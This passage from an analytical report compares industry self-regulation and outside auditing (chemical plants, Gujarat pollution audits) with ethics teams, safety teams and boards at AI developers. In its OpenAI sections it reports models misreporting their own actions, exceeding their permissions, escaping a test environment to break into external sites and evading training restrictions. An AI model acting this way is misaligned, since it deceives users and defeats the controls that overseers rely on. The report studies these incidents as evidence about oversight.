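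Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Meeting the programme's codes now costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, even though nothing has changed in Louisiana. If pollution there then falls, the programme is a plausible cause. The method assumes that the Louisiana plant does not copy what engineers learned in New Jersey.

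An earlier version of their paper, which covered 2,735 plants and 1,523 companies, found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee compared with similar plants owned by non-members. In several of its estimates, joining raised members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. The average plant was reducing this figure by about 6 percent a year, so joining cancelled out roughly a year of progress.

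Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents, where *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found an improvement. Companies may have had their own reasons to take the safety codes more seriously, because an explosion makes the news and damages the company's own plant, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

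### Why companies took a free ride

Companies that share a reputation face the same collective action problem as villagers who need a road, since each would prefer the others to pay. As with Olson's rulers, those with a larger stake have more reason to pay. Suppose $10 million of cleaner equipment improves the industry's reputation enough to earn it an extra $30 million. A company with 1 percent of the industry would get back only $300,000, but one with 40 percent would get back $12 million and so would profit even if it paid for all the equipment. This helps explain why large companies were keener to join.

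Membership also had benefits that did not depend on polluting less. After an accident, a company could use its membership to argue that it had followed accepted practice. King and Lenox add that a common code can act as a "smoke screen". Outsiders find it harder to tell which companies are sincere when all of them display the same logo than when each has to devise its own response to public pressure.

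Nuclear operators could also free-ride, but they were more likely to be caught. INPO's visits raised *p* in the deterrence condition, the probability that other executives would find out about a badly run plant. Executives at a Responsible Care meeting knew little about a company beyond what it had chosen to say about itself. There were also fewer nuclear operators to keep track of, and they had less to lose by helping one another because regulation limited competition between them.

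The chemical association later accepted that its soft approach was not enough. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders had to verify, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed a certificate from an independent auditor. The pollution figures in the studies above end in 1996 and 2001, so they cannot show whether these changes worked.

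Under certification, an outside auditor assesses a company instead of the company assessing itself, but two problems remain. First, the auditor mainly checks whether the company has a proper system for managing its risks, and a company can have an excellent system on paper and still pollute. Second, the company hires the auditor.

### What happened when Gujarat's factories stopped choosing their auditors

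Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has used paid auditors to monitor pollution since 1996. Under rules set by its High Court, certain highly polluting plants must have an audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who can lose their licence for filing a false report.

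Plant owners, auditors and the regulator agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. So some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system. Their experiment ran for two years and included all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 of them at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

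1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use him.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
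4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' findings under both systems. The table shows the approximate percentage of readings within the legal limit, as implied by the researchers' estimates.

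| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85 | 56 |
| New system | 67 | 62 |

Under the old system, auditors wrongly reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. They also seem to have deliberately chosen false figures just below the limit, which satisfy the rules and can be written down without measuring anything. For airborne particles, auditors placed 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, whereas the engineers found only 19 percent of plants there.

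The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The reduction therefore did not happen because the new system attracted more honest people. Some false reports remained, and auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

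### Cleaner factories, but only the dirtiest ones

More accurate reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the reduction look larger, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

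The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters. Plants slightly over the limit probably had little reason to clean up, because they had little to fear from an honest auditor. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent when they found a reading more than ten times the limit.

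The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped when the bonus began, at the start of the second year. But the bonus was not assigned at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

The researchers argue that each change would have been much weaker on its own. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no back-checks could have kept the money and carried on inventing figures. If he faced back-checks but still had to find his own clients, he would have wanted plants to know him as lenient. Reputation mattered in this market too, but it rewarded leniency, because Gujarat's factories, unlike Greif's traders, had every reason to avoid people known to be honest.

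The engineers who did the back-checks had no business relationship with the plants, but over a period longer than two years they might have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of about $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, though they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### What supply-chain auditors write down

The Gujarat experiment provides little evidence about auditors' skill or how well they know a site, but there is evidence on both from factories that supply large brands. Many brands have a code of conduct covering issues such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, and send auditors to check whether their suppliers follow it. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world.

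Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, according to the authors' summary of the study. They also recorded fewer when the team had visited the same supplier before, when its members had less experience or less training in how to audit, and when all of them were men. But *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier account of the research, reports that auditors with better educational qualifications did not find significantly more violations than their less educated colleagues.

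These are associations, and the number of violations recorded depends on how many exist, how many the auditor notices and how many the auditor is willing to write down. A factory may have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed those found on the first. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run. Nobody went back to these factories to check the audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat, so it is hard to separate these explanations.

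The Gujarat results still make the finding on payment easier to believe, because they show that auditors can change what they report when their incentives change. The finding on training concerns a different problem. An honest auditor may fail to recognise a blocked fire exit, and paying him from a central pool would not help with that. INPO addresses this by borrowing people who run reactors themselves, although they may be gentler with a colleague who could inspect their own plant next year.

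### When an outsider can afford to report bad news

Outside reviewers are more likely to report bad news if the organisation they criticise cannot deny them future work. The random assignment of auditors in Gujarat took that power away from the factories. INPO's inspectors have some of the same protection, because no single operator can replace them with a friendlier team. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors keep this power, as do AI developers that choose and pay their own evaluators.

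But an auditor who is independent of the client can still be careless, so somebody also has to check the auditor's work. Back-checks need to cover only a fraction of the audits, as long as the auditor cannot predict which ones. A body that inspects its own industry could likewise let a regulator repeat a few randomly chosen inspections.

The report then has to reach somebody who will act on it. Andrew King, who carried out the Responsible Care study with Lenox, notes in the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. The other chief executives took INPO's ratings seriously, but Peach Bottom's owner ignored their opinion until the NRC stepped in. In Gujarat, accurate reports changed little at plants that the regulator was unlikely to punish.

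It is harder to decide whether the public should also see the reports. Operators can be frank with INPO partly because it keeps its findings confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC did not have to release INPO reports it had received in confidence. If the reports were public, any admission could end up in a lawsuit or a newspaper, and staff might tell the inspectors less. But because the reports are confidential, people who live near a reactor cannot tell whether INPO has been strict with its operator, and they have to trust the NRC to find out.

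## What have safety teams and ethics boards at AI developers been able to stop?

Technology companies began hiring specialists in AI ethics in the late 2010s, mainly to look for problems such as bias against particular groups. Companies that build the most capable models later added safety teams. Most of these staff have no authority to hold back a product.

Evidence on what safety teams and ethics boards have achieved comes mostly from anonymous interviews and a few disputes that became public. There is also one prominent case from September 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, cancelled a release after its own safety tests.

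### Selling ethics to product teams

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI at large technology companies. The interviewees rarely met open hostility, and product teams often said they were happy to help. But ethics staff usually could not require a review or a change, so they had to persuade teams one at a time. One interviewee, called Kate in the paper, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. Another, Dave, found out who had influence in a team before presenting his results to it.

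Ethics teams tended to fail to persuade managers when their requests threatened a launch date. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Managers also turned down requests to delay a launch while the team fixed a problem, according to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an account of the same research. Other managers wanted proof in numbers. An intern's team had to show that a company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by making it less engaging, and he never saw anyone do this.

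The same intern had three managers in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. A reviewer who has spent months earning a manager's respect loses most of the benefit when that manager moves to another team.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examined whether ethics staff changed products, using interviews conducted between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. They had far more say over measuring a problem than over fixing it, because measurement places little burden on a product team, while a fix may delay the launch or remove a feature. One applied scientist joined a major project three months before launch and learned that the product would ship whatever the ethics team found. That company had clear ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure, so this is a plain case of decoupling between formal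 policy and practice.

Some disputes ended in compromise. In one, an ethics team wanted to restrict what users could ask a new generative AI product to do with certain sensitive material. The product team refused because it saw that ability as a selling point, but it accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice on other parts of the system.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams gave way mainly in three situations:

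1. *Legal risk.* One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called a change a legal requirement, it would override any objection from executives. The ethics staff were then borrowing formal accountability from the law.
2. *Product quality.* Product teams had their own reasons to fix faults that would drive customers away, such as a chatbot that made things up.
3. *A crisis.* During elections or after bad publicity, ethics staff could briefly impose fixes that they would otherwise have had to negotiate. Some of these fixes grew into permanent projects.

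When a problem falls outside these categories and solving it would also hurt the product, one manager said, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today."

Neither study checked these accounts against the companies' records. People who felt ignored may have been more willing to talk, although many people bound by confidentiality agreements declined to speak to Ali and colleagues. Most interviewees worked on issues such as fairness and misinformation, and all the interviews took place before companies built the safety procedures they use for today's most capable models.

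### More formal reviews, same priorities

More recent research suggests that ethics work has become more routine. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, ethics work usually depended on individual enthusiasts, and some checks for bias began as casual conversations at work. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated staff, compulsory checklists and committees drawn from several departments. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

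Several people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed at the companies with the most developed procedures said that every high-risk product had to pass a review. Reviewers could require essential changes before release and defer less urgent ones. Compulsory review means the ethics team no longer has to be invited, but it doesn't settle who prevails when the team and a senior manager disagree, and it can become a formality.

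More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than product development. That total combines old and new studies, so it cannot show whether this improved over time, but Deng and colleagues found the same complaint in papers from 2024 and 2025. Staff still said that their teams were small and that the people whose products they were reviewing set their deadlines.

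The review contains little evidence on whether products turned out differently. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Kalev and colleagues could compare each employer's diversity programmes with the people it later promoted, but no public record shows what an AI product would have been like without its reviewers. Five of the review's nine authors worked at Microsoft Research, so they were partly describing their own industry.

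### Four public disputes

The interviews omit the names of companies and products, so readers can't trace what happened next, but they can for four well-known disputes.

| Body | Mandate | Access | Objection | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external advisory council, 2019 | Advise on difficult questions about AI | None yet, as it never met | None | Google dissolved it |
| Google's Ethical AI team, 2020 | Study the harms of AI | Worked inside Google, which had to approve its papers | Risks of large language models | Both of its leaders had gone within three months |
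| Axon's AI ethics board, 2022 | Advise on police technology | Briefings on products in development | Drones armed with Tasers | Axon paused the project and nine members resigned |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2024 | Research how to control future AI | Worked inside OpenAI, which promised it a fifth of its computing power | Too little priority for safety | Both of its leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it |

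None of these bodies had the power to block a product. The two internal teams did research and did not approve releases, so their history is better evidence of whether a company tolerates and funds criticism than of whether it obeys a reviewer.

### Google's council and its researchers

Google announced an AI ethics council in March 2019 with eight outside members, who were to meet four times that year. One was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against her appointment because of her views on transgender people and immigration, and one of the other members withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

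The council failed before it could object to anything, so we can't know from it whether Google would have listened. But it illustrates a difficulty with encompassing groups. Google had apparently wanted a range of political opinion, and a body open to everyone affected by AI would have to include people who disagree about what good conduct is. Members of Tsai's temple communities largely agreed about that.

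Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team together, co-wrote a paper arguing that large language models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudices from their training data and could mislead people with fluent text. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standard for publication. Gebru set conditions for staying and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google would not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says that Google fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, alleging that she had broken its security rules.

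Dean was a respected computer scientist in the same research community as Gebru, so the dispute was closer to embedding in Tsai's sense than most corporate disputes are. Many researchers inside and outside Google condemned the company. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff for the doubts that Gebru's departure had raised. Google promised to change how it reviewed research and handled the departure of senior employees, but it did not bring her back. The paper appeared in March 2021, and Google continued to develop language models.

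Google was slow to release its chatbots. According to a Wall Street Journal article from March 2023, its executives had refused to let outsiders use an early chatbot, on at least one occasion because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to release a competing chatbot, Bard. The New York Times reported that two of Google's reviewers tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements, and that the head of their department altered their assessment. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks. Google released Bard in March 2023 and described it as an experiment.

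In the deterrence formula, ChatGPT's success greatly increased *G*, the gain from releasing a chatbot early. Google's standards had kept it from releasing one while it saw little to lose by waiting. In February 2025 Google also relaxed its limits on what it would build, removing from its published AI principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

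### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for police, set up its ethics board in 2018. The members were outsiders, including lawyers, technologists and former police officers. Their one clear success came in 2019, when they advised the company not to put face recognition on its cameras, partly because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed.

Three years later, the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. Shortly afterwards, in May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much more ambitious plan than the one the board had rejected. The board criticised him publicly. Within days, Smith paused the project and nine of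 the board's twelve members resigned, saying they had lost faith in the company.

The public objection and its aftermath probably restrained Smith, though the vote alone had not. The major drawback was that the members gave up any influence over Axon's later decisions. Axon formed a new advisory council, and in 2023 it bought a company that makes drones for police and military use.

The success of 2019 was also temporary. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun to test Axon cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on a watch list. The board had objected to the technology as it stood in 2019, and Axon said the technology had since improved, so the test did not necessarily break a promise. Even so, the board's advice seems to have kept face recognition off Axon's cameras for more than six years, a longer effect than any of the other three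 bodies can claim.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Leike and Sutskever both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Fortune later reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the share it had promised. Sutskever gave no such explanation, and his departure probably also had other causes, because he had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove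 chief executive Sam Altman six months earlier.

OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. John Schulman, who took over responsibility for alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), left that August for Anthropic, a rival where Leike had already gone to do similar work. In October 2024 OpenAI closed another team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for more powerful AI. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had also disbanded a team responsible for promoting the company's mission.

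Closing a team does not necessarily end its work, and OpenAI kept other staff who tested models before release. But a promise of resources evidently gave little protection, because the company could decide each month whether to honour it. NASA's safety staff had a similar weakness before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 (Reuters, carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model was more capable than its predecessors and could complete longer tasks without human help. OpenAI had planned to introduce it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its tool for programmers. Before the cancellation, the company's safety teams had seemed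 to win little and not to last.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse in two respects than GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month. It was more deceptive, because it did not always tell users accurately what it had and had not done. It was also worse at "scope authorization", or staying within its permissions. It sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking, or tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

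These faults were connected with an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. A persistent model is more useful, but it may also push past obstacles that are there to stop it. Jain said that the new model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, The Wall Street Journal did not say which two evaluations the model had done worse on. It is also unclear how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI had set the standard before it saw the results.

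News reports attribute the decision to OpenAI but don't name the person who made it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, under which the chief executive or someone he chooses makes all final decisions about deployment. An internal safety advisory group only makes recommendations. OpenAI may have changed these rules since, and it may not have used the same procedure for faults such as these. If it did use this procedure, the safety staff supplied the evidence and someone with formal authority chose to act on it.

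### Why OpenAI may have listened

All three situations that Ahlawat and colleagues identified were present in some form. The first was a crisis. In July, two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Another had gained access to an Australian health database. On 20 September, an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline during training. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused much of the work on its most capable models. None of these incidents involved GPT-6.1 Astra, but another one soon after its release would have been very embarrassing for OpenAI.

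Researchers and government officials were also pressing for stronger oversight, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The head of Anthropic had asked the industry to slow down, and Altman had publicly agreed with him. A few weeks later, releasing a model that had done worse on safety tests would have made that agreement look insincere.

The faults also made the model a worse product. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files and accounts needs to know what the agent has done, and does not want it to act without permission. OpenAI's customers would have been among the first to suffer, so the decision does not show that a safety team could stop a model that customers liked but that endangered other people.

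OpenAI may not have lost much by cancelling the release either. It had introduced two other GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson said that more would follow soon. It also intended to use the basis of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training, according to a Russian-language report, InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), so it kept much of the work that had gone into the model. Still, the news came out the day before its annual developer conference, where it would normally want to show something new.

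OpenAI has not always held back a model that scored worse than earlier ones. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI had released the model in early September. The institute's tests differed from OpenAI's own, so the two decisions are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a poor result does not automatically lead to cancellation.

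These circumstances make the case weaker evidence, but it still counts. OpenAI had a finished model, a launch planned for the following month and a strong competitor, and it gave up the launch after its own staff reported problems. None of the four earlier disputes had a comparable result. The case is good evidence that internal testing can stop a release when the people in charge already have reasons to be cautious. We do not know what OpenAI would have done with the same results a year earlier.

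In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Jackson credits OpenAI for cancelling the release but objects that a private company should not make such decisions. The objection matters even to someone who trusts OpenAI's current managers, because a company that can cancel a release on its own could later reverse that decision. Some developers have given boards or trusts written powers over such decisions, which at least makes it harder for one executive to reverse them.

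### Resignations make news, but quiet successes do not

These cases are a poor guide to how often internal reviewers succeed. Suppose a safety team objects to 50 planned releases. Managers accept 45 of the objections and overrule five, and one of those five leads a reviewer to resign in public. Newspaper readers learn only about that failed objection, although 90 percent of the team's objections succeeded. If managers had accepted five and overruled 45, readers might still have heard about only one.

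Companies have little reason to publicise what their reviewers stop, because they would have to admit that they had nearly released something harmful. Google's refusal to release its early chatbot became widely known only in 2023, in a story about how its caution had let competitors get ahead. Many successes are also too small, or happen too early, for anyone to notice. Even the reviewers may not know what they have prevented. The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed found it difficult to measure harms that had not happened, which made it harder to justify their budgets.

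Failures can also stay hidden. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped this requirement after Vox reported it. Several people told Ahlawat and colleagues about problems that made headlines after the release of a generative AI product. People inside the company had known about the problems beforehand, they said, but nobody had prioritised them. No one had publicly resigned over these problems, so they would not appear in a list of famous disputes.

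The GPT-6.1 Astra case became public in a different way, when OpenAI's head of safety systems discussed it with reporters. Her account may be accurate, but a company can choose which of its decisions to explain. The Free Press Journal describes the cancellation as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, but outsiders cannot tell how many others there have been.

A more reliable count would need a record of every serious objection, written before anyone knew the outcome. The record would show what the reviewer had seen, who made the decision and whether the product changed. NASA had such a record for Discovery's launch in 2006. AI developers could publish similar figures for each release without revealing technical secrets. Outsiders could then compare the objections that managers accepted with those they rejected, including those that led no one to resign.

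## What can boards, trusts and audit functions do that advisers cannot?

An adviser who objects to a release has to persuade the person who wants it. A body with written powers may be able to delay the release or replace that person without their agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both created bodies with such powers, and Meta has one that can overrule some of its decisions. These powers are only useful if the body learns about problems in time, and if staff and investors accept its decisions.

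### Designing an ethics board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five main choices for a company setting up such a board: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and what resources it has. The table shows how these choices are likely to affect the board's independence and its access to information. The paper's reasoning is based on a handful of existing boards, and it does not measure the effects.

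| Choice | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Reporting to the company's directors lets the board go around managers | Reviewing each release brings it closer to the models than advising on strategy does |
| Legal structure | A company can less easily disband a separate legal entity | Employees hear more than outsiders do |
| Membership | A company has less influence over a board that picks its own new members | Full-time members have time to learn how the company works |
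| Decision rule | A board with binding powers depends less on managers' goodwill | A board that can call its own meetings can respond to new information |
| Resources | Funding paid years in advance gives the company less leverage | A budget lets the board hire its own experts |

Choosing a legal structure involves the hardest trade-off. Members of an internal board already know whom to ask about a problem, but they are employees, so managers can close the board or hold back their careers. An external board can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding, but it depends on public information and whatever the company shares. The company could bury an important fact in a long document without technically withholding it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that boards cross-check several sources, including a few trusted employees.

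A company may also choose to ignore a binding decision. The worst legal consequence is that it has to pay damages for breaking the contract, and it might accept that cost if it gained enough from the release. Even a board with legal powers may therefore need to rely on publicity or the threat of resignation.

Rules that seem minor can matter too. A board that meets only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency, and one that needs a large majority to act will often do nothing. An ethics board can also make a company less careful if other teams check less because they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

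### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, was the only ethics board with binding powers that Schuett and colleagues found. Meta pays several years' funding in advance into a trust, which covers the board's budget of about $20 million a year. Meta appoints the trustees, but the board helps to choose its new members. Board members serve three-year terms, which the board can renew twice.

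If the Oversight Board decides that Meta should restore a post, Meta has to do so. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies, but Meta only has to consider these and reply. By the board's own count in late 2025, Meta had carried out about three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That is a high proportion for advice, but the count gives a small clarification of the rules as much weight as a major change in policy.

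Meta can also change its policies without waiting for the board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and not following its usual procedure.

Restoring one post costs Meta very little, which may be why it was willing to give the Oversight Board control over such decisions. Releasing a new AI model is also a single decision, but it can be worth billions of dollars. The Board is therefore good evidence that a company will accept binding review of small decisions, but weak evidence that it would accept such review of large ones.

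### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had more formal power than almost any other review body at an AI developer. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. They did not answer to investors, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

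On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned.

Altman returned after five days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. California Insider reports that his conditions for returning included removing the original board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

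The directors were entitled to dismiss him. David Schizer, a law professor who later testified as an expert for Elon Musk, said a nonprofit's board can appropriately dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, Piedmont Exedra reports. But the directors could not make 700 people stay and work for his successor.

### Why the board lost

Much of the evidence about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit in which Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused Altman and others of abandoning its charitable purpose. A jury sided with Altman in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, because Musk was not suing over the dismissal.

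Altman told the court that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he felt bad about the misunderstandings. Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Sutskever, one of the four directors who dismissed him, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Courthouse News reports that former directors also testified about OpenAI's safety processes.

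If the directors had good reasons, they failed to explain them to the staff. A law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to review the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority and had not expected to destabilise the company. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or any warning to important stakeholders. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety.

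Employees also had money at stake. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. Microsoft's offer meant they could threaten to leave without much fear of unemployment. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, gave another explanation in a 2024 interview. She said employees had heard that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that some were afraid to oppose him.

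All of these explanations could have mattered at once, but better communication alone might not have saved the board. Sutskever knew the reasons for the dismissal as well as anyone, yet he signed the employees' letter and said publicly that he wanted to reunite the company.

The letter worked rather like the temple wall in West Gate, because employees could see how many of their colleagues had signed. Altman belonged to the group whose support mattered most, and the directors who dismissed him were mostly outsiders to it. Informal accountability was strong at OpenAI that week, but the directors, rather than Altman, lost their standing.

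### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Delaying a model's release is less drastic than dismissing a chief executive, and so less likely to provoke a revolt. OpenAI's new board gave a committee some responsibility for such decisions, although at first the committee could only make recommendations. Altman was a member when OpenAI (2024) announced the committee that May. He left in September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee and the full board would have authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

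The committee's powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors have to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed to the following:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
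- It can require the company to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds.
- A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair does not sit on the company's board, but can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

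The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A court in San Francisco can settle disputes over the California memorandum. This is another case of Bovens's accountability in the shadow of hierarchy, because OpenAI would risk a dispute with the state if it ignored the committee.

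Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would not say in late 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and adds that Kolter had met no pushback.

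This is stronger evidence of influence than there is for any of the earlier boards at AI developers. But Kolter did not say in his testimony when or why the committee requested the delays, so it is hard to know how much they hurt the company. Managers may have accepted the delays because they respected the committee, or because it asked only for delays they could easily tolerate.

The committee's independence is also limited. When Not For Private Gain published its report, all the other members of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board, so most of the people overseeing the company were overseeing themselves. The report found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Its members work part-time and depend heavily on briefings from the managers whose decisions they review, as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme's engineers.

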